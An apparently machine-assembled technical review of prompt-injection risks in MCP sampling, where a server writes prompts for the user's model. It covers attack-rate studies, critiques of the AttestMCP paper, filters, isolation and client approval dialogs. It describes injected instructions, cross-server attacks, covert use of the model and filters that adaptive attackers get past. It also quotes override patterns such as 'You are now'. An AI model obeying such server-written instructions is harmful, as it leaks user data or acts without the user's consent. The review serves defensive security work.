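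CVE records would probably miss this kind of abuse even if it were common, because they usually describe faults that a developer can repair, such as a server failing to check its inputs. The security firm Cyata found three such faults in Anthropic's own Git server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, an attacker could use injected text to overwrite or delete files, and Anthropic released fixes in December 2025. A server that uses sampling to request a story exploits no such fault, because the client is doing what the feature allows.

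One published vulnerability record, GHSA-345p-7cg4-v4c7 in the GCVE database, mentions sampling. The flaw arises when a developer shares one server object among several users' sessions. Messages that a tool sends while it runs, including sampling requests, can then go to the wrong user. A prompt built from one user's file could reach another user's client, which might run it on the second user's account. The cause is a programming mistake on a non-malicious server, so this case falls outside Unit 42's threat model.

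Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, has a database entry on injection through sampling. One scenario in the entry depends on server messages having no label that shows their origin. In another, a weather server uses sampling to reach a database server's tools, which would work only if the host made those tools available during the request. The entry doesn't link either scenario to an actual attack.

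Malicious servers do exist, however. A catalogue of MCP vulnerabilities by the GitHub user sammorrowdrums cites the package postmark-mcp as a real case of a server that became malicious after users had approved it, but doesn't connect the case with sampling.

The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because few clients support sampling, so attackers have few possible victims and less reason to try. Theft of this kind would also be hard to detect if the client keeps no log of completions.

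## Experiments on attack rates and message authentication

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) appears to contain the only published measurement of how often a model complies with a malicious sampling request, a question Unit 42 left open. In tests on three models from 2024, 67.2% of sampling attacks succeeded. The paper also proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP, and reports that it reduced the success rate to 11.3%.

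Neither number deserves much weight, because the paper contains several errors and omits details needed to interpret the numbers. Its proposals are more useful than its measurements. They include proof of a server's identity and limits on what a server's text can reach, but only the limits are likely to help against a malicious server.

### The experiment

To separate the weaknesses of MCP from the general tendency of language models to follow injected instructions, Maloyan and Namiot ran attacks both through MCP servers and through direct function calls, in which the application runs a tool's code with no protocol in between. They kept the tools, injected text and prompting style the same, and matched the network delay.

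The test set had 847 attack scenarios. The researchers adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two benchmarks of attacks on models that use tools. They wrote the other 137 to cover sampling and attacks that spread from one server to another. Four of the five servers did ordinary work with files, Git repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the fifth was a hostile server built for the tests. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

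| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a file or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Instruction in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack that spreads between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | No baseline | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

According to the abstract, MCP raises attack success by "23-41%". The differences in the table are 16.6, 23.7 and 41.6 percentage points, so the abstract omits the smallest difference and labels percentage points as percentages. Maloyan's October 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, corrects the range to 16.6–41.6 points.

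The cause of these differences is less clear. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest one to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers, but a model that calls several functions directly also reads all the results in one conversation without boundaries. Part of the gap may come from how the test client formatted the text, since MCP doesn't prescribe how a host presents a tool's result to the model.

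### What the 67.2% measures

Sampling has no baseline because a function that an application calls directly has no standard way to request text from the model. The 67.2% rate therefore doesn't measure how much MCP adds to the risk. The nearest comparison is the 52.1% rate for instructions in a tool's response, but Maloyan and Namiot don't report whether they used the same injected text for both attacks.

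The rate was 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Llama 3.1. The paper doesn't give the number of sampling scenarios, only a total of 137 for sampling and cross-server attacks combined. If half of those were sampling attacks and each ran once per model, the margin of error on each rate would be about 11 or 12 points. The 13-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o could then be due to chance.

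A larger problem is that Maloyan and Namiot don't define success for a sampling attack. When an instruction arrives in a tool's response, success is easy to recognise, because the user asked for one thing and the model did another. In a sampling request, however, the model is supposed to follow the server's prompt. A success rate of 67.2% is low if following the prompt is enough to count, but high if the model also has to do something harmful.

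Maloyan and Namiot also report that 42.1% to 61.2% of the sampling attacks, depending on the model, extracted sensitive context. Clients attach no such context by default, and they don't describe what their test client attached or whether anyone reviewed the prompts. Between 31.7% and 44.6% of attacks reportedly persisted across sessions. A completion ends with the request, so the test client must have stored something, but they don't explain what. These rates may depend on the test client as much as on the models.

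### Tests on newer models

No MCP benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the sampling test. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling as an MCP feature, but none of the 17 attacks in its February 2026 version uses it. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 attacks, none of which involves sampling. The main server-side and host-side attacks in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) don't include it either.

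*When MCP Servers Attack* defines "sampling abuse" as making the user's model work for the attacker, and gives the example of a poem generator that secretly has the model draft advertisements. The researchers built demonstration servers for all twelve of their attack categories. Sampling abuse is only one of several variants in two of those categories, so the demonstrations may not include it.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, shows how much the choice of model matters for related attacks. The researchers gave nine models the same tools, agent program and limits, and ran five variants of each of 25 attacks three times per model, for 3,375 trials in total. The attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Some of the attacks, such as one that redirects the network connection, work whatever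 the model does.

None of the 25 attacks uses sampling, but in two of them, as in sampling, outside text instructs the model. When the instruction was in a file the model read, the attack never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and always succeeded against GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. When it was in a tool's response, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials with the two Claude models, 46.7% with GPT-5.5, and every trial with Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. Each rate is based on only 15 trials.

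Attack success rates also vary by host. Yang and colleagues tested finished products, running each attack 15 times. Direct prompt injection never succeeded on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, but it succeeded in 26.7% of attempts on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1 and in all attempts on the code editor Cursor.

The current attack rate for sampling could therefore be far above or below 67.2%. Even the low rates for the newer Claude models may not apply to sampling, because in those tests the model had a user's task to protect, and a sampling request may not have one.

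### Two errors about who supports sampling

Maloyan and Namiot's example of a server's capability announcement includes sampling, but in the specification the client declares sampling. The mistake undermines one of their main claims, that a server which first announces only data resources can later escalate its privileges by sending sampling requests. Whatever the server announced, a host that hasn't declared sampling to it has no reason to run the prompt. If the host has declared sampling, the server's requests aren't an escalation.

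The researchers also examined three hosts, Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9, and reported that none of them marks sampling messages as coming from a server. They don't report sending a sampling request to any of the hosts, or say whether the hosts could have handled one. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that Cursor supported neither resources nor prompts, two of MCP's basic features, so it probably didn't support sampling either. Few clients had adopted sampling by then. A host without sampling has no sampling messages to label, so the finding may describe a missing feature instead of a security fault.

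The criticism of the protocol still holds despite both errors, because the specification doesn't require a client to show where a sampling request came from.

### The parts of AttestMCP

AttestMCP adds five mechanisms to MCP.

- Capability certificates state who a server is and what it may do. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, signs each one. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains run authorities and recognise one another's signatures. A commercial server would prove control of its internet domain, and an open-source server would be tied to its maintainer's account at a package registry. In an emergency, an authority should revoke a certificate within four hours.
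- Message authentication codes show whether a message is genuine. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, using a method called HMAC-SHA256. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the message came from someone with the key and nobody altered it on the way.
- Origin marking attaches the server's name to each sampling request, so that the client can tell it apart from what the user typed.
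- Replay protection stops an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again. Every message carries the time and a random number. The client rejects messages older than 30 seconds and any number it finds among the last 1,000 from that server.
- Consent for data flow means that the user has to approve before data from one server reaches another.

When a server has no certificate, the client can accept it with a warning, ask the user, or reject it. The researchers make the first option the default during the transition. They acknowledge that if most servers stay unsigned, users will leave that setting on and lose the protection.

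*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a lighter form of the certificate. The server publishes a signed description of itself at a fixed web address, and the host checks this description before admitting the server. This leaves MCP's messages unchanged, whereas AttestMCP adds a signed block to each one.

AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check a new certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already stored the result. Maloyan and Namiot put a typical model response at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, so the added delay is small, and users would notice the consent prompts far more.

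### The price of isolation

Isolation between servers limits what one server's output can do to another. The researchers measured cross-server attacks at three levels of isolation, along with the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

| Isolation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in standard MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
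| Strict: no flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation prevents the tasks that people connect several servers to do. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a user who asks the agent to read a configuration file through one server and then query a database through another.

A weaker measure, a system prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, lowered attack success only from 61.3% to 47.2%. Attack success also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% when the compromised server was the only one to 78.3% when it was one of five.

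According to the paper, AttestMCP uses the middle isolation level by default, but its reported cross-server attack rate is 8.7%, the same as under strict isolation. AttestMCP's other mechanisms might have happened to lower the rate from the middle level's 31.7% to 8.7%. More likely, the researchers tested the extension with strict isolation or copied the strict figure into the results. If so, the reported protection comes with 61.8% task completion, not the middle level's 87.4%. Replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise the simple average of the four attack rates under AttestMCP from about 13% to 19%.

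The overall fall from 52.8% to 12.4% is also inconsistent with the rates for the four attack types. Even if the types had different numbers of scenarios, any weighting of their rates that gives 52.8% without the extension gives at least 13.7% with it.

In his thesis, Maloyan reports that the attack rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4% on the same number of scenarios, but he leaves the sampling attacks out of the results table. He also credits the 12.4% to a larger package of defences that runs code written by the model in a sealed environment. The January paper doesn't mention this mechanism, so it is unclear which defences produced the 12.4%.

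The size of the reduction also depends on how people behave. The researchers assumed that users carefully review every request to move data between servers, but they acknowledge that real users may habitually click "Allow". They didn't test attackers who try to bypass AttestMCP. The paper also doesn't specify whether the hostile server had a valid certificate. If it had none and the client rejected unsigned servers, the attacks would have failed for that reason alone, and the test would provide no evidence about hostile servers with valid certificates.

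### What authentication can prove

Authentication can prove who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but not that the content is safe. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't address attacks in which a server with valid credentials serves malicious content. A malicious server that sends its own sampling requests fits that description. The reported drop in sampling attacks from 67.2% to 11.3% is therefore hard to explain unless other parts of the extension caused it. The researchers attribute it to isolation and origin marking.

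If the developer of a file summariser turns malicious, the tool still has a genuine certificate, and its secret key still produces valid codes for every prompt it writes. Replay protection doesn't affect it, because it can write a new prompt at any time. Revoking the certificate would stop it, but only after somebody has noticed the abuse.

The certificate could still help in a narrower way, by listing permissions. A client could refuse sampling requests from any server whose certificate doesn't permit them. This would keep most servers from using sampling, though a host can already do this by not declaring sampling to them. A summariser has an obvious reason to request the permission, so an honest authority might well grant it.

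Certificates also offer limited protection against look-alike servers. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides to find out how malicious servers reach users, and attributed 34% of the routes to packages with names that closely resemble a real one. The owner of such a package could obtain a genuine certificate for its name, so the host would have to compare that name with the one the user meant. This check would be worthwhile, since a look-alike server succeeded in 94.8% of the trials by Birhan and colleagues.

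Message authentication codes are useful when someone other than the server interferes, for example by altering messages on the network or forging them on a shared gateway. Encryption already prevents much of this, and separate connections normally keep one server from sending messages over another's connection. Maloyan and Namiot argue that encryption is insufficient when a server may be compromised, but whoever controls a compromised server probably also controls its key.

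Tests of a different system support the distinction between identity and behaviour. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) compares ways of checking remote tool servers against six kinds of misuse during a tool's operation. Neither a standard OAuth login nor a one-time check of the server when it connected blocked any of them. A check of the server's permissions blocked four. The complete system, which checks each call against the server's current state, blocked all six. The test suite was small and used a simulated verification service, so the results are stronger evidence that a single check at the start is weak than that the full system works well.

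### Stopping a correctly identified server

Labelling prompts with their origin could help if somebody acts on the label. For example, a user who sees that a request for a short story came from the summariser can question it. The client doesn't need cryptography to add this label because, as Maloyan and Namiot concede, it already knows which connection the request came through. They argue that the protocol should make the label compulsory.

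A label for the model is harder to use. A host can instruct a model to treat marked text in a tool's result as information and to follow only the user. But in a sampling request, the marked text may be the entire prompt, so a model that ignored its instructions would have nothing to do. The host could tell the model to answer without revealing data from other servers or calling the host's tools, but leaving that data and those tools out of the request would be safer. If the server returns the completion as a tool result, the label also has to stay on it. Otherwise, the main model will read an instruction from the server with no sign of where it came from.

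Isolation is the control most likely to stop an attack from a correctly identified server, because it works even when the model follows the malicious prompt. For example, it can keep the summariser's text from triggering a call to the email server, however persuasive the text is. The consent version depends on the user paying attention. The strict version removes that dependence but prevents a third of the tasks from being completed.

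In the thesis, Maloyan similarly adds a permission table to AttestMCP that lists which tools the model may call in a session and with which arguments. The client fixes the table before the model reads any untrusted text, and the model can't extend it. Maloyan notes that a tool call caused by an injected instruction still receives a valid signature because it passes through the same legitimate client, so the table has to limit the damage. An attacker can still misuse a permitted tool with permitted arguments.

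Such a table would have blocked the unrequested file write in Unit 42's attacks, provided that the session didn't need to write files. It would not have stopped the attack that made the assistant talk like a pirate, because that attack called no further tool. It would also have let the extra story through, because the server requested the story under its own name and received it over its own connection. No other server was involved, so there was no data flow for the user to refuse.

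## Tests of content validation

A permission table limits the damage after a model has followed a malicious prompt, whereas content validation is meant to stop the attack earlier. In published tests, filters stop many known attacks but do much worse once attackers adapt to them. Very few of these tests used sampling requests. A host gets stronger protection by running the server's request in isolation and treating the response as untrusted, though this makes some tools less useful.

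### The two checkpoints

The host can first check a request when it arrives. It then has the whole prompt, including the system prompt, any images or audio, and the descriptions of any tools the server offers. It can also identify the server that sent the request and, since the July 2026 revision, the tool call the request belongs to. For the file summariser, the host can compare the prompt with a call to summarize_file on a quarterly report, but it can't verify that the text in the prompt is the report unless it can open the file itself.

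The second checkpoint comes after the model has run and before the client returns the completion to the server. It is the last point at which the host can keep data from a remote server. The host can check the completion's length and format, search it for private data, and look for tool calls that the task doesn't need.

Neither checkpoint covers the tool result that the server sends afterwards, so the host has to check that text separately. Keeping a copy of the completion to compare with the result helps, although the two may also differ because an honest server reformatted the text.

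### Format checks

A format check tests whether a message has the structure the protocol requires. Each message must have a permitted role and content type, and each tool result must match a tool call. Ordinary code can check these rules exactly, so it doesn't flag valid messages.

The *validation* module in the Model Context Protocol's official Python library compares the tool results in the last message with the tool calls in the message before it, and ignores everything earlier. The module is part of the library's server package, so it can help an honest developer find mistakes, but a hostile server can leave it out. The client therefore needs its own check.

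A well-formed message can also contain a false history, because the server can attribute any text to the model. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol text makes this harder to detect because it recommends against keeping the list of messages between requests. A client that follows this advice has no earlier copy for comparison, though it could keep a short fingerprint of each completion.

### Unit 42's recommended filters

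Unit 42 recommended pattern filters for both the prompt and the completion. The prompt filters would search for text that imitates a system message, role-play openings such as "You are now", and content hidden in invisible characters or in Base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits. The completion filters would search for unexpected tool calls, links to malicious domains, and standing instructions such as "For all future requests". Unit 42 also suggested flagging unusual token use and removing control characters.

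Unit 42 says in the article's summary that it will "examine and evaluate" mitigations, but it reports no tests of them. It didn't repeat its three attacks with a filter on, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. In principle, the checks on completions cover two of the attacks, since the pirate rule was a standing instruction and the file write was an unexpected tool call.

Some of the patterns also occur in legitimate requests. The specification's example of a system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the role-play opening on Unit 42's list. MCP sends images and audio as Base64, so a filter that searches for Base64 has to distinguish those fields from text.

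Many clients may not have even simple filters. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven MCP clients handle malicious tool descriptions. Five did no static validation, so they passed the server's text to the model without checking it. The researchers didn't test sampling requests, but a client that doesn't check tool descriptions probably doesn't check prompts either.

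### Why a filter can't just reject instructions

An instruction addressed to an AI model is suspicious in a web page or an email, because the user wanted only information from it. In a sampling request, however, the server is supposed to write instructions, so a filter that rejected every prompt containing instructions would reject every useful request.

The filter therefore has to determine whether an instruction belongs to the task. The host can compare the prompt with the tool's name and description, but the server supplies both, and a dishonest developer can describe a tool broadly enough to cover almost anything. It is better to compare the prompt with the user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in general, criticising existing defences for evaluating each piece of incoming text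 instead of enforcing the user's task.

Such a comparison would probably catch a short story attached to a code summary. It would have more trouble with a summary that recommends a particular software package, because a recommendation can be a normal part of a code review. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tested a model that strips injected instructions out of data. Some of the injections it missed were presented as a necessary step of the legitimate task. A malicious sampling server can easily present an injection this way because it decides what steps the task includes.

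Structural separation keeps instructions and data in different places, so the host can apply different rules to them. Sampling code often mixes the two. For example, a summarising tool in the Model Context Protocol's Ruby guide joins "Please summarize:" and the document into one user message.

The strict templates that Unit 42 suggests would help here. A host could store an approved prompt for the summariser, with a slot for the document, and let the server fill only the slot. Any instruction inside the slot would then be suspicious, as it is in a web page. But the host would have to review a template for every tool, and servers that compose their prompts at run time would stop working. An instruction in the document would still reach the model.

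### An audit of a layered filter

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports what is probably the most informative test of a filter for MCP, which the filter's developers ran themselves. It examines the individual decisions of CASCADE, a filter that runs entirely on local hardware. One layer matches text against rules, another measures how closely the text resembles 565 reference examples, and an optional third uses a local Llama 3 model to review doubtful cases. CASCADE then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

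The test corpus had 5,000 records, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless. Because referral is one of three possible outcomes, the detection rate depends on whether a referral counts as a detection.

| Configuration | What counts as a detection | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of all records referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule engine | Any match | 61.05% | 6.05% | None |
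| Pipeline without Llama 3 | Referral or block | 94.77% | 11.70% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline without Llama 3 | Block only | 0.80% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | Referral or block | 94.77% | 11.70% | 38.6% |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | Block only | 42.28% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

Without Llama 3, the pipeline detects almost 95% of attacks only if a person handles more than two thirds of the records. That share would be lower in real traffic, because about 70% of this corpus was malicious. The pipeline referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless records to a person, so a host that received almost no attacks would refer roughly one request in ten. Adding Llama 3 shortened the queue by blocking 1,492 of the referred records, 49 of them harmless. Each review took about 2.5 seconds.

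The corpus also made the task too easy. Nearly two thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and contained attack phrases of their own, while the fifth appeared only around harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper detected 72.84% of attacks with no false alarms, which was better than the 93-pattern rule engine.

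After removing wrapped texts and duplicates, the researchers found a detection rate of 85.84% and a false-alarm rate of 21.13%. These are better estimates of performance on new material, but they are probably still optimistic because the developers had tuned the system on the same corpus. The false alarms included a question about repairing a cracked pipe.

Outsiders can recompute all these counts from the published decisions, but they can't fully reconstruct how CASCADE reached those decisions. The developers didn't keep the script that added the wrappers, and the system didn't log the final scores or the thresholds in force. The released code contains four different values for the referral threshold. Llama 3 also gave inconsistent verdicts within 23 of the 360 groups of identical texts that it reviewed.

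The documented blocking rule took effect only among the first 48 requests. Every later block in the run without Llama 3 came from a component designed to inspect outputs. The corpus contained no outputs, so the pipeline ran this component on the first 100 characters of each input, and words such as "password" triggered it. It blocked 23 harmless requests, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The audit therefore provides no evidence of how well a filter checks outputs.

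Only five records had the label "sampling abuse". The rule engine detected two of them, and the full pipeline flagged all five. With so few cases, the pipeline's true detection rate for sampling abuse could be as low as 57%, even if the five were typical.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Few filters for MCP achieve a false-alarm rate of 1%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other defences and found a usable false-alarm rate for only three. MINDGUARD had the lowest, 0.9%, and detected 91.2% of attacks at that setting. MINDGUARD needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a host that uses a commercial model over the internet can't run it.

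Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's hosts receive 100,000 sampling requests a month, of which 10 are malicious. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would flag 9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to check them all, and might well stop reading carefully before finishing.

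If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were malicious, the same filter would flag 900 attacks and 990 harmless requests, so almost half of the alarms would be real. If only 10 requests were malicious but the filter had CASCADE's false-alarm rate of 11.70%, the company would get about 11,700 false alarms.

Blocking requests automatically saves the reviewer's time but interrupts legitimate work. If errors were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 10% of harmless ten-request tool loops. Errors are often correlated, though, because a server tends to reuse the same wording. The host can therefore group alarms by server and template, so that a person reviews a legitimate template once instead of every time it triggers an alarm.

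### When attackers adapt

Most filter tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Averaged across defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were run on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability and the fixed attacks on 420, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

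Dedicated classifiers have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested four detectors, including Google's Model Armor, and human attackers got past all of them.

The researchers noted that making the detectors stricter would cause more false alarms on harmless text, and that the detectors already raised more of these than the other defences tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that filters inside the channel under attack cannot guarantee protection against adaptive attackers, but are still useful as one layer among several.

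*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine defence configurations meant to protect secrets in a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the model's responses in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

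A host could check completions against a list of forbidden strings to keep known passwords or keys from reaching a server. This works best when the host knows in advance what must not get out. It can't catch a misleading summary, because no list of strings defines one.

### How well 2026 models resist injection

The newest models resist injected instructions much better than models from 2024. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in outside content. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give these results from Anthropic's comparison.

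| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so Astra may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. The result can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because OpenAI averaged over single queries instead of allowing 15 attempts.

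Attack success depends on both the number of attempts and the setting. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%.

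These tests measure whether a model sticks to the user's task when outside text conflicts with it. They apply when an honest summariser passes on a file with a hidden instruction, but the protection may be weaker there because the file arrives in a user message, where the model normally gets its instructions. The tests are of little use for assessing a hostile server, because its prompt may be the only task the model has.

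### An isolated model call

A host can limit what a request can access instead of depending on detection. The protocol allows the host to give the model only the server's messages, without conversation history or data from other servers. The host can also withhold its own tools and not declare support for tools in sampling, so the server can't offer any.

The host requires a fixed output format and checks it with ordinary code. The tighter the format, the less a server can do with the completion. If the model must choose one of eight categories, the answer carries at most three bits of information. A three-point summary leaves room for an instruction or a web address, even if the host limits its length.

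The host treats both the completion and the tool result built from it as untrusted data. The safest option is to show the result to the user as plain text without passing it to the main model. If the result has to go to the main model, the host can keep the server's name attached and require approval for any tool call that follows.

These limits work even if the model fully follows a malicious prompt. The completion can't reveal the user's earlier conversation, because the model never received it, and the sampling request can't call the host's tools. If the tool result contains a written command, the host won't act on it without approval. The pirate rule could still work, but only if the main model read the result.

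How much functionality is lost depends on the task. A file summary loses little, since everything the model needs is in the file. The travel server needs the user's preference for a morning flight, which the main model would have to send as an argument in the original tool call. Servers that depend on tool loops would stop working. If the main model can't read the results, the user can't ask it follow-up questions about them.

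Fixed formats also take work, because a sampling request has no dedicated field for an output schema and the usual workaround, a forced tool call, isn't available in an isolated request. The host would have to define a format for each tool. A company with ten approved servers could do that, but the maker of a general code editor probably couldn't. No published experiment appears to have measured how many sampling tasks would still work under these restrictions.

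Isolation doesn't stop a server from using the model for its own purposes. Only the output format or a usage limit would hinder this. Correctly formatted content can also be wrong. If the server tells the model to leave a large loss out of a quarterly report's summary, the host receives three correctly formatted points, and the user would have to open the report to notice the omission.

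## Approval and scope limits in deployed clients

Most MCP clients avoid the risks of sampling by not supporting it. Among those that do, Microsoft's two code editors ask the user for permission, while the libraries appear to leave that step to each application's developer. Asking for approval works for a single short request, but a tool loop soon produces more text than a person can be expected to read. A standing permission with narrow limits would probably protect users better, because the limits still apply when nobody reads the prompts.

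### How many clients support sampling

On 25 May 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's list of clients, *Example Clients*, had 113 entries, and 17 of them (15%) listed sampling as a feature. Two of the 17, the agent framework mcp-agent and the coding agent VT Code, listed only partial support. The other 15 included Visual Studio Code, the open-source agent goose and the testing tool Postman. Claude Code, Claude Desktop, ChatGPT, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI didn't list sampling.

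The 15% is only a rough guide to support. Volunteers maintain the list, and it leaves out Visual Studio, Microsoft's other development environment, which has supported sampling since September 2025. Several entries are libraries for building clients, so one entry could represent many applications or none. The list also doesn't show how many people use each client.

In October 2026, *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compared the documentation of Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code, Zed and Gemini CLI, and found that only VS Code's mentioned sampling. The page also reported a test in which Claude Code 2.1.292 connected to a server that recorded what the client declared. Claude Code declared elicitation (requests for information from the user) and roots (the folders a server should work in), but not sampling.

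In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) attributed the low adoption partly to the complexity of a correct implementation. He wrote that it needs human approval, a way to select models, security measures and, since November 2025, support for tool loops.

Elicitation, like sampling, needs a dialog. It joined the protocol seven months after sampling, yet 16 clients on the May 2026 list support it, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Building a dialog was therefore evidently not what kept those three from supporting sampling. Their developers may have been more concerned about the cost and risk of running other people's prompts, or may have seen little demand. There was demand among VS Code's users. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025), announcing VS Code's support in *The Complete MCP Experience*, called sampling "perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability".

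### Permission dialogs in two editors

VS Code added sampling in June 2025. The announcement by Kirschner and colleagues shows a menu where the user selects which models a server may use. A user could limit a file summariser to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for their own work.

A user who tries a sampling server in VS Code has to allow the server's request, and an additional dialog appears the first time, so the editor probably remembers part of the user's answer. Kirschner and colleagues wrote that users keep control of security, privacy and costs, but they didn't say whether users can read the full prompt and completion, or whether a request can access the conversation or the editor's tools. Both points matter more for privacy than the choice of model, which mainly affects the bill and which company processes the data.

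VS Code has an earlier checkpoint, when a server starts. According to its documentation, the user must confirm that they trust a server before it first runs, and again after its configuration changes. The editor skips the confirmation dialog if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file, mcp.json.

A program can also change after the user trusts its configuration. In one of the documentation's examples, the configuration names the package for Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, without specifying a version. A later release could therefore run under the old trust decision. A malicious update would have whatever access the user had already granted, including any lasting permission to use the model.

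On macOS and Linux, users can run a local server in a sandbox that limits the folders it can write to and the internet addresses it can contact. VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically. The user would no longer have to confirm each call to the summariser's summarize_file tool, but the server couldn't send the completion to an arbitrary address. It's unclear from the documentation whether automatic approval also applies to sampling. The sandbox's network rules wouldn't block a sampling request, because a local server sends it directly to the editor.

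Visual Studio handles sampling more simply. According to Microsoft's *Getting the most out of MCP in Visual Studio* (2025), users have nothing to configure, and any server that supports sampling can use it. Before a sampling call, the editor shows all details of the request in a dialog and waits for the user to confirm. The article doesn't mention a review of the completion, a limit on models or a rule about host context.

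Microsoft's article misleadingly says that the dialog appears when Copilot, the editor's assistant, decides that a sampling call would help. Copilot chooses the tool, but the server decides whether to request a completion and writes the prompt. A user who believes that Copilot wrote the prompt has less reason to check it. Starting the dialog with the server's name would correct this impression, but Microsoft doesn't say whether its dialog includes the name.

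Microsoft's example also shows how much a user might have to read. The Playwright server takes the structure of a web page and has the model write test scripts for it. That structure can run to thousands of lines for an ordinary page and may include text written by strangers. The user would have only one dialog in which to spot an instruction hidden in that text.

Companies can restrict which servers their employees run. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) describes a company-run list of approved servers. The default policy allows every server, and a stricter one blocks those not on the list. In September 2025, only Insiders, the preview edition of VS Code, enforced the stricter policy. The regular edition displayed the list but let every server run. Both policies apply to whole servers, so a company can't use them to approve the summariser's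 tools while refusing its sampling requests.

### What the libraries leave to developers

Clients built with MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK) have sampling off by default. To turn it on, the developer registers a callback, a function that the SDK runs when a sampling request arrives.

modelcontextprotocol.info tested this behaviour by connecting the SDK to its test server with and without callbacks. Without them, the client declared no capabilities. With them, it declared sampling, even though the test's callback was written to answer every request with an error. The declaration therefore shows only that the application has registered a function. It doesn't reveal whether that function asks a person, runs the prompt immediately or refuses everything.

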